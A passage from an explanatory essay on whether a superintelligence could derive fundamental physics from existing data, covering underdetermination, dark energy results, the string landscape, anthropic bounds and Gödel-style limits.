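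$$\pi \times 1.6\times10^{-7} \approx 5.0\times10^{-7}\ \text{radians}$$

This is the whole of the unexplained drift, and general relativity later gave the same figure.

Astronomers abandoned Vulcan because nobody could find it, despite several reported sightings. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's orbit ruled out Hall's law in 1903. Better calculations can therefore sometimes eliminate a rival explanation without a new experiment, and a superintelligence would be good at such calculations.

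The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have had more trouble with rival theories nobody had thought of than with known ones. In 1850 curved spacetime would have fitted the observations as well as Newton's law did, but no one had proposed it. A superintelligence could presumably think of many such rivals to today's theories, which would make it harder to choose among them. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Farmer, 2026) makes this point about AI. Physicists already have string theory and loop quantum gravity, in which space itself comes in discrete units, and they lack evidence that favours either. An AI could add another candidate, perhaps a better one, but it could not supply the missing evidence.

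Farmer also gives less weight to explaining a known result than to predicting a new one. This rule is sensible for people, who can adjust a theory until it fits. But the freedom to adjust a theory matters more than whether the theory came before the result. Einstein could not adjust his formula for Mercury, whereas Eddington had many ways to adjust his formulas for the constants.

### Why low-energy experiments reveal so little

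Physicists can estimate how bad underdetermination is for quantum gravity, and the weak force shows how the estimate works. A heavy particle called the W boson carries the force behind radioactive beta decay. When particles exchange a W at energy $E$, the strength of the process is proportional to

$$\frac{g^2}{M^2-E^2} = \frac{g^2}{M^2}\left(1+\frac{E^2}{M^2}+\dots\right)$$

where $M$ is the mass of the W and $g$ is how strongly it interacts, in units where the speed of light is 1. In beta decay $E$ is typically about 0.001 GeV, and $M$ is 80 GeV, so the correction $E^2/M^2$ is about $1.6\times10^{-10}$. Enrico Fermi described these decays in the 1930s with a single constant, which corresponds to $g^2/M^2$. His theory worked well, but a W ten times heavier that interacted ten times more strongly would have produced practically the same decays.

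Before experimenters at CERN made W bosons in 1983, theorists had predicted the particle's mass quite accurately, using a theory that related it to other measurements. So low-energy data can be very informative to someone who already has the right theory, but they are much less useful for finding out which theory is right.

The same reasoning applies to any effective theory. If unknown physics sits at energy $M$, its effects at a lower energy $E$ shrink by some power of $E/M$, usually the second. For a collider at $10^4$ GeV and physics at the Planck scale,

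$$\left(\frac{10^4}{10^{19}}\right)^2 = 10^{-30}$$

Theories of quantum gravity that reduce to general relativity and the Standard Model, and add nothing new at lower energies, should all predict the same collider results to about 30 decimal places.

More data would not help. A count of $N$ events has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the total, so physicists would need $10^{60}$ collisions to detect a change of one part in $10^{30}$. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN produces about a billion collisions per second, so it would take $10^{51}$ seconds, while the universe is only about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds old.

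No one can simply build a bigger machine, either. Economist Writing Every Day's *Will LLMs get us the Missing Data for Solving Physics?* (2025) reports physicist Brian Greene's remark that testing string theory would take an accelerator as big as a galaxy. Scaling up the LHC's 27-kilometre ring by a factor of $10^{15}$, with the same magnets, gives a circumference of nearly 3,000 light years. This is smaller than our galaxy, but the estimate ignores the energy that protons would radiate while circling.

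However, the constants of the low-energy theory are not suppressed in this way. The electron's mass, for example, may well depend on what happens near the Planck scale. If a theory with no adjustable parameters predicted that mass correctly to ten digits, physicists would have strong evidence for it without building a new collider. Such a prediction would probably be the best support for the claim that existing data may be enough, but no theory has made one so far.

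### Where high energies might still show through

The estimate of $10^{-30}$ also assumes that physicists are looking for a small change in something that happens anyway. An event that otherwise never happens is much easier to notice. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan holds 50,000 tonnes of very pure water, and the part that physicists search for proton decay contains roughly $7.5\times10^{33}$ protons. If protons lasted $10^{33}$ years on average, seven or eight would decay every year, and each decay would give off a flash of light. A detector like this can therefore test physics at $10^{15}$ GeV or above, far beyond the reach of any collider.

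Neutrino masses may already be a signal of this kind. The original Standard Model has a symmetry that forbids them. If physics at energy $M$ breaks the symmetry, the effect shrinks by only one power of $M$, and the mass comes out at roughly

$$\frac{v^2}{M} = \frac{(246\ \text{GeV})^2}{10^{15}\ \text{GeV}} \approx 0.06\ \text{eV}$$

where $v$ is the strength of the Higgs field and $M$ is set to $10^{15}$ GeV. Experiments show that the heaviest neutrino has a mass of at least about 0.05 eV. This is suggestive, but right-handed neutrinos that interact extremely weakly with the Higgs field could produce the same masses without any new physics at $10^{15}$ GeV.

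Small effects can also add up over long distances. Some approaches to quantum gravity suggest that very energetic light travels slightly slower than other light, by a fraction of about its energy divided by the Planck energy. For light at 31 GeV this is only $2.5\times10^{-18}$, but over a journey of seven billion years it would delay the light by more than half a second. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope detected a photon with that energy less than a second after the start of a distant explosion, which left little room for the effect. Observations of a brighter explosion in 2022 tightened the limit about tenfold.

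The early universe was hotter than anything people can make. Many cosmologists think it went through a burst of rapid expansion called inflation, at energies that may have been as high as $10^{16}$ GeV. At that energy the suppression is only $(10^{16}/10^{19})^2 = 10^{-6}$. Inflation would have produced gravitational waves that left a pattern in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation that remains from the early universe. Astronomers have not found that pattern yet, and because there is only one sky to measure, even a perfect telescope could measure it only with limited precision.

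### Discoveries that theory had not led physicists to expect

If theory were a good guide to what exists, experiments should seldom surprise theorists. Some of the most important ones did.

Carl Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer discovered the muon in cosmic rays in 1936. It behaves like an electron but is 207 times as heavy. In 1935, Hideki Yukawa had predicted a particle of about that mass to carry the force that holds nuclei together, so for about ten years many physicists took the muon for Yukawa's particle. Then an experiment in Rome, published in 1947, showed that muons that stop in carbon usually decay before a nucleus can absorb them, so the nuclear force does not act on them. The physicist Isidor Rabi is said to have asked of the muon, "Who ordered that?" There is still no good answer, because ordinary matter does not contain muons and a theory with a single generation of particles is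 already consistent.

In 1957 experiments showed that the weak force distinguishes left from right. Physicists then expected the laws of physics to stay the same if one swapped both matter for antimatter and left for right. Under this combined symmetry, a particle called the long-lived neutral kaon could never decay into two pions. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and two colleagues found about 45 such decays among 22,700.

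The accelerating expansion of the universe was a milder surprise. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) explains that people had assumed gravity was slowing the expansion until two teams found in 1998 that it was speeding up. But Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) recounts that the cosmologist Joshua Frieman was already studying the possibility of a "missing energy". He and a colleague began planning a workshop on it in 1997, and at first only a few dozen people signed up.

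These cases do not all count equally against a superintelligence. In 1997, a better reasoner might have been much more confident than Frieman's contemporaries that the missing energy existed. A better reasoner might even have suspected the 1964 result beforehand, because the universe contains more matter than antimatter. Andrei Sakharov pointed out in 1967 that this excess could have developed from equal amounts only if the laws treat the two differently. The muon is the hardest case for the no-data claim, since no known principle requires the muon to exist.

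### Whether dark energy is changing

Cosmologists may now be encountering another surprise. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, its density never changes. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) tests this by mapping galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 500 million light years apart. Astronomers measure how large that separation appears at different distances from us to work out how fast the universe expanded at different times.

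Dark energy's pressure divided by its energy density is called $w$. Cosmologists usually let it change in a simple way:

$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the size of the universe compared with today. A cosmological constant has $w_0 = -1$ and $w_a = 0$.

Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, combined DESI measurements of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars with cosmic microwave background data. The combined data favoured dark energy that changes over time at 3.1 sigma. Adding supernovae gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the sample. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 4.2-sigma result about once in 37,000 tries.

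The evidence has since weakened to 3.2 to 3.4 sigma, because astronomers have improved their calibration of the supernovae (Lahav and Shah, 2026, *ΛCDM in a courtroom*). Chance alone would produce a 3.2 sigma result about once in 700 tries, and in a Bayesian comparison it corresponds to odds of only about 5 to 1 in favour of dark energy that changes over time. Physicists normally require 5 sigma for a discovery.

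One of the fits that Lahav and Shah list has $w_0 = -0.80$ and $w_a = -0.72$. When the universe was half its present size, $w$ would then have been

$$-0.80 - 0.72\times 0.5 = -1.16$$

When $w$ is below $-1$, the density of dark energy grows as space expands, which the simplest physical models of changing dark energy do not allow. A cosmological constant is also hard to reconcile with laboratory experiments on neutrinos. If dark energy is constant, the astronomical data imply that the three neutrino masses add up to less than 0.048 eV, but the experiments require at least 0.058 eV.

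Calibration remains the main worry. According to *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), an error of a few hundredths of a magnitude in the brightness of nearby supernovae relative to distant ones could imitate changing dark energy. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of South Pole Telescope data, found that the preference for changing dark energy was below 3 sigma with two of the three current supernova samples. But Kolonia, Li and colleagues, in *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (November 2026), allowed for the possibility that the surveys' stated uncertainties were wrong and still found the preference. Astronomers are divided. Catherine Heymans told Schilling that she was "very convinced", while George Efstathiou was confident that the DESI team had misinterpreted its data.

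DESI finished its planned survey in April 2026 with more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and Berkeley Lab (2026) expects the first dark energy results from the full survey in 2027. So the data needed to determine whether dark energy is constant or changes over time may already exist, and a superintelligence could perhaps analyse them much faster than DESI's 900 researchers. But before DESI began collecting data in 2021, nobody could have found the answer by reasoning alone, because general relativity is compatible with both possibilities. A theorist who relied on simplicity would have chosen constant dark energy.

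### Attractive theories that failed

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest grand unified theory, which treats the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as parts of a single force. It sorts the 15 particle states of one generation into a group of five and a group of ten, and it explains why the charges of the proton and the electron match. It also allows quarks to turn into lighter particles, so protons should eventually decay. Their average lifetime is roughly

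$$\tau \approx \frac{M^4}{\alpha^2 m_p^5}$$

where $M$ is the energy at which the forces unite, $\alpha$ is the strength of the unified force and $m_p$ is the proton's mass. With $M = 5\times10^{14}$ GeV and $\alpha = 1/40$, this comes to about $3\times10^{30}$ years. More careful calculations allowed up to about $2\times10^{31}$ years.

By 1983 a detector in an Ohio salt mine had shown that the proton's lifetime for the main decay predicted by the theory was at least $6.5\times10^{31}$ years. Super-Kamiokande has since raised the limit to $2.4\times10^{34}$ years, more than a thousand times longer than the simplest theory allows. More complicated grand unified theories have not been ruled out, partly because the lifetime grows as the fourth power of $M$, so protons last ten thousand times longer if the forces unite at ten times the energy.

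Supersymmetry seemed at least as promising. In the Standard Model, quantum effects from physics near the Planck scale should push the square of the Higgs boson's mass up to around $10^{36}$ GeV², but the measured value is about $1.6\times10^4$ GeV². Unless something cancels these effects, the theory's numbers have to balance each other to about 32 digits. Supersymmetry gives every known particle a heavier partner whose effects provide the cancellation, but this works well only if the partners are not much heavier than about 1,000 GeV. Many physicists therefore expected the LHC to find them soon after it started high-energy collisions in 2010, but it has found none. In simple versions of the theory, experimenters have ruled out partners of the gluon, the particle that carries the strong force, up to about 2,300 GeV.

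The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that this expectation was a matter of taste. Calling a 32-digit coincidence improbable requires knowing how likely different values of the constants are, and people can observe only one set. She is right that the argument has to assume how likely those values are, although many physicists would still want an explanation for a coincidence of that size.

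Like Dirac's prediction of antimatter and Einstein's theory of gravity, these theories were mathematically consistent and explained something that had looked accidental. Before the four were tested, theorists could not tell which would survive.

### Accepting a theory without tests

String theory has had no direct test for decades, yet many of the people who work on it trust it. The philosopher Richard Dawid has tried to explain when such trust is reasonable. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, sets out three arguments:

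- **No alternatives:** scientists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one.
- **Past success:** earlier theories in the same field that met similar conditions usually turned out to be right.
- **Unexpected explanation:** a theory that people developed for one problem turns out to explain others as well.

Underdetermination links these facts to the theory. If very few theories can account for the existing data, scientists are less likely to find alternatives, and the theory they have is more likely to be right. So a failure to find alternatives is indirect evidence for the theory. Dawid counts a theory as right if it agrees with every possible measurement up to a given energy, since even very successful theories may not be strictly true.

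Dawid rejects arguments from elegance because nobody can measure elegance and there is no independent reason to think elegant theories are more likely to be right. He also holds that none of his three arguments is strong enough alone. For example, theorists might fail to find an alternative because they aren't clever enough, but the field's past success is a reason to doubt that explanation.

The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk attacked this approach in *Nature* in 2014. They accused Dawid of changing the standard of evidence by letting theoretical arguments substitute for observations. As counterexamples, they gave two beautiful theories that observations had refuted, the simplest grand unified theory and the steady-state theory, in which the universe had no beginning. Ellis and Silk proposed asking the supporters of any theory what evidence would persuade them to give it up. If no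 evidence would, the theory was not science in their view.

Dawid replies that they misread the word "confirmation". In Bayesian statistics, evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all. He says that no theory has ever been established without empirical tests, and he does not expect this to change in physics. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, accepts that physicists have always used non-empirical arguments to decide what to work on. He objects that Dawid's vocabulary blurs the difference between a promising theory and one that people would trust with their lives. The dispute is partly about words, but Rovelli illustrates the danger with the string theorist Joseph Polchinski, who put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%.

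Rovelli also disputes the facts behind the arguments. Supporters of loop quantum gravity say their theory has no alternatives either, given their own assumptions. He also lists failed predictions by string theorists, including a negative cosmological constant, black holes at CERN and supersymmetric particles light enough for the LHC to find. Some of these predictions came from optional versions of the theory, so their failure counts for less. Still, the failure to find the particles has to lower the probability of string theory if finding them would have raised it.

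Hossenfelder's objection to Dawid is more sociological. Scientists tend to work where there are jobs, grants and colleagues, so if they find no alternatives to a theory, the reason may be that few people looked. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) adds that careful physicists seldom say there are no alternatives. They usually mean that their theory is the best available, which is a much weaker claim.

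The argument from past success depends on which theories one counts. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) objects to including general relativity, because Einstein checked his work against Mercury's orbit as he developed it and there were rival theories. The Higgs boson is a better example for Dawid, since theorists trusted it for decades before experimenters found it. But supersymmetry met similar conditions and failed at the LHC. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) reports Dawid's 2020 reply that his argument needs only starting assumptions that are plausible in a successful field. Part of the disagreement is whether fundamental physics has recently been such a field.

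### A more thorough search for alternatives

A superintelligence would be much better than people at looking for alternatives to a theory, and the need for a job wouldn't influence its search. If it found none, the argument from no alternatives should become stronger. An invented example can show by how much.

Suppose there are three possibilities. A known theory may be the only one that fits the data. It may have nine equally good rivals that a search could find. Or the right theory may break an assumption that every searcher makes, so that no search would find it. Suppose too that people have a 20% chance of finding each of the nine rivals, while a superintelligence has a 90% chance. The table shows the probabilities if the search finds no rival.

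| | Before any search | People find no rival | A superintelligence finds no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory is the only one | 45% | 74% | 82% |
| Nine findable rivals exist | 45% | 10% | about 0% |
| The right theory breaks a shared assumption | 10% | 16% | 18% |
| Chance that the known theory is right | 50% | 75% | 82% |

The superintelligence almost eliminates the rival theories that a search could find, but the probability rises only to 82%. A better search cannot raise it further unless the searcher also questions the shared assumption.

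A superintelligence could question more assumptions than people do, but it would then probably find rival theories. Low-energy data constrain theories of the Planck scale so weakly that many different ones may fit. If so, finding them would weaken the argument for string theory, or for whichever theory people preferred.

It is also unclear what a complete search would cover. Davis (2016), in *Automating the foundations of physics, starting from the experiments*, asks what language could express every possible theory and experiment. A program that weighs statements about electrons must already have the concept of an electron, and people can hardly describe an experiment without using some theory. Solomonoff induction treats theories as computer programs and considers every program, but then the alternatives never run out. Any theory that fits the data has an alternative that makes the same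 predictions until 2040 and different ones afterwards. The useful question is how much simpler the best theory is than its nearest serious rival, which brings back the problem of how to measure simplicity.

A superintelligence might do better to prove that no alternatives exist under stated assumptions. The bootstrap results for string amplitudes are early examples. Such a proof would remove any doubt about whether a cleverer search could find an alternative, so physicists could concentrate on the assumptions. Some of these, such as supersymmetry, are claims about nature that only observation could establish.

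Dawid holds that people have to learn from experience how far to trust arguments for a theory that hasn't been tested. He thinks that if some form of non-empirical argument had been right every time for many generations, it would be irrational not to rely on it. A superintelligence could build such a record in fields where experiments take weeks, such as the physics of new materials. If it predicted thousands of results correctly, people would have good reason to trust its calculations. They would have less reason to trust its choice of a theory for the Planck scale, because new materials obey laws that physicists already know.

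## Whether the constants of nature can be derived at all

A theorist who found the right form for the laws of physics would still need the values of the constants. In 1596, Johannes Kepler tried to derive the distances of the six known planets from the Sun by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres. The fit was fairly good, but the distances turned out to be accidents of how the solar system formed, and other stars have planets at quite different distances. By contrast, Johann Balmer found a formula in 1885 for the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible spectral lines without knowing why it worked, and quantum mechanics later explained it.

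If a deeper principle fixes the free parameters of physics, a good enough reasoner might calculate them. If they instead vary from region to region, a reasoner has to observe its surroundings to learn which region it is in. Physicists have worked out this possibility in most detail in string theory, which once seemed the best hope for deriving the parameters from a deeper principle.

### How a theory without constants allows many worlds

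String theory has no adjustable pure numbers. Its one basic constant is a length, the size of the strings, and even the strength of their interactions is the value of a field. The physicist Bert Schellekens recalls in *The Emperor's Last Clothes?* (2008) that "string theory has no free parameters" was once a popular slogan. But one set of equations can have many solutions. In *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* (2007), Bousso compares this with ordinary matter, where a handful of particle types can form a huge variety of molecules and materials.

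The variety in string theory comes from extra dimensions. The theory needs nine dimensions of space, so six of them have to be curled up too small to notice, as a sheet of paper rolled into a thin straw looks like a line from across a room. Their shape determines which particles and forces exist at low energies. In the simplest early models, for example, the number of generations of particles was half of a whole number that describes the holes in the shape. A 1984 draft of the first paper to use these shapes stated that "very few are known", but the published version omits the remark. A later catalogue contains at least 30,000 shapes. By 1986 Andrew Strominger had found so many further possibilities that he wrote that "all predictive power seems to have been lost".

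Each shape can also stretch and bend without gaining or losing holes, often in hundreds of independent ways. Particle masses and the strengths of forces depend on these adjustments, so the constants would drift if nothing held the shape in place. Fluxes help hold it. A flux resembles magnetic field lines passing through a ring, except that it passes through holes in the extra dimensions and comes only in whole units. Changing the number of units changes the shape, the constants and the energy of empty space. Physicists call each long-lived arrangement a vacuum, and Leonard Susskind named the whole collection the landscape in his 2003 paper *The Anthropic Landscape of String Theory*.

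### Counting the worlds

Bousso and Polchinski (2000), in *Quantization of Four-form Fluxes and Dynamical Neutralization of the Cosmological Constant*, used fluxes to explain how the energy of empty space could be so small. This energy acts as a cosmological constant, $\Lambda$, and in their model

$$\Lambda = \lambda + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i n_i^2 q_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the contribution from everything except the fluxes, $n_i$ is the number of units of flux $i$, and $q_i$ sets the size of one unit. One would expect $\lambda$ to be somewhere around $-1$ in natural units, while the observed total is about $10^{-120}$. (The figure of $10^{-123}$ given earlier uses slightly different units.) The flux terms are positive and can cancel $\lambda$, but only in steps.

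A small example shows how the steps can combine to give a fine adjustment. Let $\lambda = -1$, and suppose three fluxes contribute $0.12\,n_1^2$, $0.125\,n_2^2$ and $0.1\,n_3^2$, where each $n_i$ is the number of flux units and can be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

| Number of fluxes | Combinations | Best choice of units | Total closest to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 16 | 2, 2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 64 | 2, 1, 2 | 0.005 |

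Each extra flux gives four times as many combinations and, in this example, brings the best total four times closer to zero. At that rate, reaching $10^{-120}$ would take about 200 fluxes. Bousso and Polchinski estimated that about 100 would be enough, because their fluxes could have more units. The extra dimensions commonly have hundreds of suitable holes, enough for that many fluxes.

Bousso's lectures also describe how the different worlds could form. Occasionally, a bubble with one unit less of some flux appears by quantum tunnelling and grows at nearly the speed of light. The space around it expands so fast that the bubbles never fill it, so the process continues forever and every combination of fluxes occurs somewhere. If this is right, the constants we measure are local accidents, like the planets' distances from the Sun.

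In Bousso's illustration, 500 holes with 0 to 9 units of flux through each give $10^{500}$ combinations. The famous estimate of $10^{500}$ has a different origin. According to Schellekens, it counts the flux choices for one particular shape, but people now often quote it as the number of worlds in all of string theory, a number that nobody knows.

*The F-theory geometry with most flux vacua* (Taylor and Wang, 2015) estimates that there are $10^{272,000}$ choices of flux. F-theory is a version of string theory in which the strength of the interaction can vary across the extra dimensions. This estimate also covers a single geometry, which has about 75,000 units of flux to distribute among 1.8 million holes. Taylor and Wang estimated that all other F-theory geometries together add only one part in $10^{3000}$. When they counted only fluxes that satisfy an extra mathematical condition, the total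 fell to $10^{224,000}$. Neither calculation shows that each choice of flux gives a stable world.

### How much data would identify our world

Choosing one of $10^{500}$ equally likely worlds takes

$$\log_2 10^{500} = 500 \times 3.32 \approx 1{,}660 \text{ bits}$$

or a little over 200 bytes. For Taylor and Wang's larger estimate it takes about 904,000 bits, as much as a small photograph. Reasoning within the theory cannot supply these bits, because every one of the worlds obeys the same equations. They have to come from observation, unless the theory also makes some worlds much more likely than others.

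A single webcam frame holds far more than 1,660 bits, but as with the falling apple, almost none of them would help identify our world. Schellekens uses an estimate that everything known about the particles and forces of the Standard Model amounts to about 80 decimal digits. The cosmological constant adds about 120, because it is so close to zero. These 200 digits come to about 660 bits, and they would leave $10^{300}$ worlds that fit everything physicists have measured. In *The Landscape "avant la lettre"*, a translation of a text from 1998, Schellekens recalls that he was once convinced existing data would identify our world.

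Even the 660 bits are hard to use. To check whether a given world has the right cosmological constant, a physicist would have to calculate $\lambda$ and the flux terms to about 120 digits each and see what remains after they cancel. Getting the missing 1,000 bits from better measurements would take another 300 digits, which is 11 or 12 more for each of the Standard Model's 26 constants. Physicists now know the top quark's mass to within about 0.2% and the up quark's to within about 3%.

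New particles would provide more data. The simplest supersymmetric version of the Standard Model has 105 additional parameters, and measuring each to three digits would give 315 digits, enough to identify our world among the candidates. But the LHC has found none of the new particles this model predicts. Even a mind that had all the data would still have to search the many candidates for the one that matches, which is a difficult computation.

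### Weinberg's bound

We can infer a great deal about the cosmological constant from the existence of galaxies. Weinberg pointed this out in 1987, when most theorists expected the constant to be exactly zero. As space expands, matter thins out, while the energy of empty space keeps the same density. Once that energy dominates, the expansion speeds up and matter can no longer gather into new galaxies.

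Astronomers knew of galaxies that had formed when distances in the universe were about 5.5 times smaller than today, and matter was therefore $5.5^3 \approx 170$ times as dense. If the energy density of empty space had been much greater than the density of matter at that time, these galaxies could not have formed. The exact calculation gives an upper limit of about $2\times10^{-118}$. If every value from 0 to 1 had been equally likely beforehand, this limit would provide about 390 bits of information. An ordinary observation can thus reveal a great deal to someone who already knows the relevant laws.

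In 1997 Weinberg, Hugo Martel and Paul Shapiro went further and estimated what value of the cosmological constant observers should expect to find. The supernova observations of 1998 implied a value close to their estimate, according to the obituary *Steven Weinberg (1933–2021)* (2023). Weinberg's argument works only if the constant can vary, and the string theory landscape offered a way for it to do so. In *The Cosmological Constant Problem, Dark Energy, and the Landscape of String Theory* (2012), Bousso called the landscape the only framework he knew of that could explain the small value without conflicting with other data, though he stressed that it was speculative.

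### Whether it was a prediction

The measured cosmological constant is suspiciously small for an anthropic prediction. Weinberg assumed that all values within a narrow range near zero are equally common among the possible worlds, so there are a hundred times as many worlds with constants up to 100 times ours as there are with constants up to ours. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, calculated what share of ordinary matter would ever turn into stars for different values of the constant. The share peaks at about 27% for values close to ours or somewhat smaller, but drops below 5% only when the constant is more than 100 times ours.

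If the number of observers is proportional to the share of matter that becomes stars, the median observer should see a cosmological constant 539 times as large as ours, and only 0.5% should see one as small as ours. That error is still far smaller than a factor of $10^{120}$. But a 0.5% chance counts against the simplest version of the argument, and Sorini and colleagues conclude that either the approach is wrong or other constants vary too. Letting other constants vary can make the problem worse, because if matter in some worlds starts out clumpier, galaxies form sooner there and can form despite a larger cosmological constant.

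The result also depends on how one counts observers in an infinite universe, which is the measure problem again. Bousso favours counting only the observers within a region that a single observer could both influence and receive signals from, which gives a value close to the measured one. Because he proposed this method after the measurement, and physicists have dropped several others because they gave wrong answers, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been in 1987.

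Schellekens also objects that the argument may be circular. The cosmological constant matters only through gravity, and physicists have no complete theory of gravity. If the right theory allows only one value, asking what would happen at other values makes no sense. He considers the argument safer for the electron's mass, because chemists can calculate how atoms would behave with heavier electrons without knowing the right theory of gravity. The electron's mass is 0.511 MeV, and if it were above about 1.29 MeV, hydrogen atoms would turn into neutrons. The existence of hydrogen therefore limits the electron to about 2.5 times its actual mass, but does not determine the later digits.

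### Top-down cosmology

Stephen Hawking wanted to use present observations more directly. In a 2003 talk, *Cosmology from the Top Down*, he argued that physicists usually reason forward from an initial state. This works for a collider experiment, where they prepare the particles and see what comes out. But in cosmology, nobody knows the initial state or can try out different ones.

In quantum mechanics a system has many possible histories, each with an amplitude, a number used to calculate probabilities. In *Populating the Landscape* (2006), Stephen Hawking and Thomas Hertog worked backward from what we observe today, considering only the histories that lead to it. For the beginning they used Hawking's earlier "no-boundary" proposal, in which the universe has no initial edge where its state would have to be specified. They then asked which pasts have the largest amplitudes, and what else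 those pasts imply. Even if the theory made nine large dimensions of space far more likely than three, this would not matter, because we already know that there are three.

Hawking and Hertog used "top-down" in a different sense from the one used so far. They reasoned from present data to past histories, whereas Einstein reasoned from general principles to laws. Hawking and Hertog's method could still make predictions, for example about patterns in the cosmic microwave background, but it does not derive the measured constants because it takes them as inputs.

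### Whether the landscape could shrink

Some physicists still hope that string theory has only one realistic solution. According to the 2006 survey *A Review of Distributions on the String Landscape*, the need to break supersymmetry might eliminate all the others. *Inflation and String Theory* (2014) calls this a minority view and says that most of the landscape probably remains undiscovered.

Schellekens thinks a unique solution would be strange. A calculation at the Planck scale would produce a single set of constants, and that set would happen to fall within the narrow range that allows complex chemistry, even though chemistry played no part in the calculation. This is a reasonable argument for many worlds, but it cannot rule out a unique theory, because the match could be a coincidence.

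He would prefer a landscape of about $10^{30}$ worlds. About 30 of the 80 digits in existing data on particles and forces could then identify our world, leaving about 50 as successful predictions. The theory would determine every other particle and force up to the Planck scale. In this case the claim about existing data would be true, except that the tiny cosmological constant would still need explaining.

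The swampland programme is a search for which worlds are impossible. In 2005 Cumrun Vafa suggested that most theories that look consistent at low energies cannot be combined with gravity, and he called these the swampland. One proposed rule is that gravity must be the weakest force. Two electrons satisfy it easily, since their electric repulsion is about $10^{42}$ times stronger than their gravitational attraction. The rule therefore hardly restricts the electron's charge.

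Another proposed rule, from 2018, would affect the landscape more. Let $V$ be the energy density of empty space, which depends on the values of various fields, and let $V'$ be its steepest slope as those values change. The rule states that

$$|V'| \ge c\,V$$

where $c$ is roughly 1 in Planck units. If $V$ is positive, the slope cannot be zero, so the fields cannot settle down and dark energy has to change over time. This gives string theorists a special interest in the DESI results. Physicists soon weakened the rule, partly because the Higgs field seemed to violate it. Both rules are conjectures, based largely on the string solutions that people know how to calculate.

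The 2018 rule reflects an older doubt about whether string theory allows any stable world with a positive cosmological constant. Shamit Kachru and three colleagues described a way to build long-lived ones in 2003. In 2008 Schellekens admitted that the sceptics' complaint, "no example of this is known in a controlled approximation", was probably defensible, though he thought they were clinging to the hope of a unique solution. In 2024 Liam McAllister and colleagues published detailed candidates, but they had not calculated all the corrections that might rule them out. Even if such worlds are impossible in string theory, the constants might still not be derivable, because dark energy could be changing or string theory could fail to describe our universe.

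### Quark masses from string models

Recently, physicists have begun to calculate particle masses from specific string models. In the models they have studied most, a quark's mass depends on how much its quantum wave overlaps with the Higgs field's wave in the extra dimensions. To calculate this overlap, they need to know distances throughout the curled-up six-dimensional shape that the extra dimensions form. Nobody has a formula for these distances, but neural networks can approximate them well.

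The first attempts used models that did not closely resemble our world. *Computation of Quark Masses from String Theory* (2024) studied a model in which the up quark has no mass and the top and charm quarks have nearly the same mass. At the very high energies where these calculations apply, the top should be 200 to 350 times as heavy as the charm.

Chervonyi, Ruehle and Tomasev (2026), in *From Top to Bottom*, showed why that model fails and looked for a better one, with help from Google DeepMind's Gemini models. At first a computer search of the old model seemed to find shapes with a ratio of 220, but the ratio fell to 2.1 once neural networks had solved the remaining equations. Chervonyi and colleagues then screened more than 63,000 other models and found exactly one that could give the up, charm and top quarks three different masses. After searching for a suitable shape and converting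 the results to ordinary energies, they got these values:

| Quark | Calculated mass | Measured mass |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 170.9 GeV | 172.6 GeV |
| Bottom | 4.56 GeV | 4.18 GeV |
| Charm | 1.30 GeV | 1.27 GeV |
| Strange | 0 | 93.5 MeV |
| Up | 2.5 MeV | 2.2 MeV |
| Down | 0 | 4.7 MeV |

Four of the six calculated quark masses are close to the measured values, over a range of almost 100,000 to 1. The calculation shows that, at this level of approximation, string theory can produce quark masses much like the real ones. The agreement is not a prediction, because Chervonyi and colleagues selected the shape for its realistic masses. The shape also has 14 adjustable parameters, and they chose how the model's Higgs fields combine.

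To turn this into a derivation, physicists would have to show that fluxes or some other effect hold the extra dimensions in that shape. Chervonyi and colleagues have not studied whether any effect does. Physicists could instead use some of the measured constants to fix the shape and then calculate the rest. If those matched their measured values to several digits, the model would have predicted them, even though nobody had explained why our region has that shape.

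## Limits from logic and computation

A physicist with the right equations and the right vacuum might still be unable to work out everything that follows from them. Stating a complete theory, proving every truth about the world from it, and computing its predictions in practice are separate tasks, and a mind could do the first without being able to do the other two.

The Game of Life shows how much these tasks can differ in difficulty. Its entire physics fits in one sentence: a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Yet no general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever die out. A computer could in principle calculate the state of a large pattern after $10^{40}$ steps, but this might take longer than the universe has existed.

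### What Gödel proved

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no finite, consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can settle every question about whole numbers. As Hawking (2002) explains in *Godel and the End of Physics*, Gödel gave every formula a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then built a statement G that amounts to "G cannot be proved from these axioms". A proof of G from the axioms would lead to a contradiction. So if the axioms are consistent, G has no proof from them, which makes it true. Adding G as an axiom doesn't help, because the larger set has an unprovable statement of its own.

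Alan Turing found a related limit in 1936. Suppose a program could always predict whether any other program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and does the opposite of what the first predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. Determining whether a program will stop is called the halting problem. It is undecidable, which means that no single method answers every case, although many individual cases are easy.

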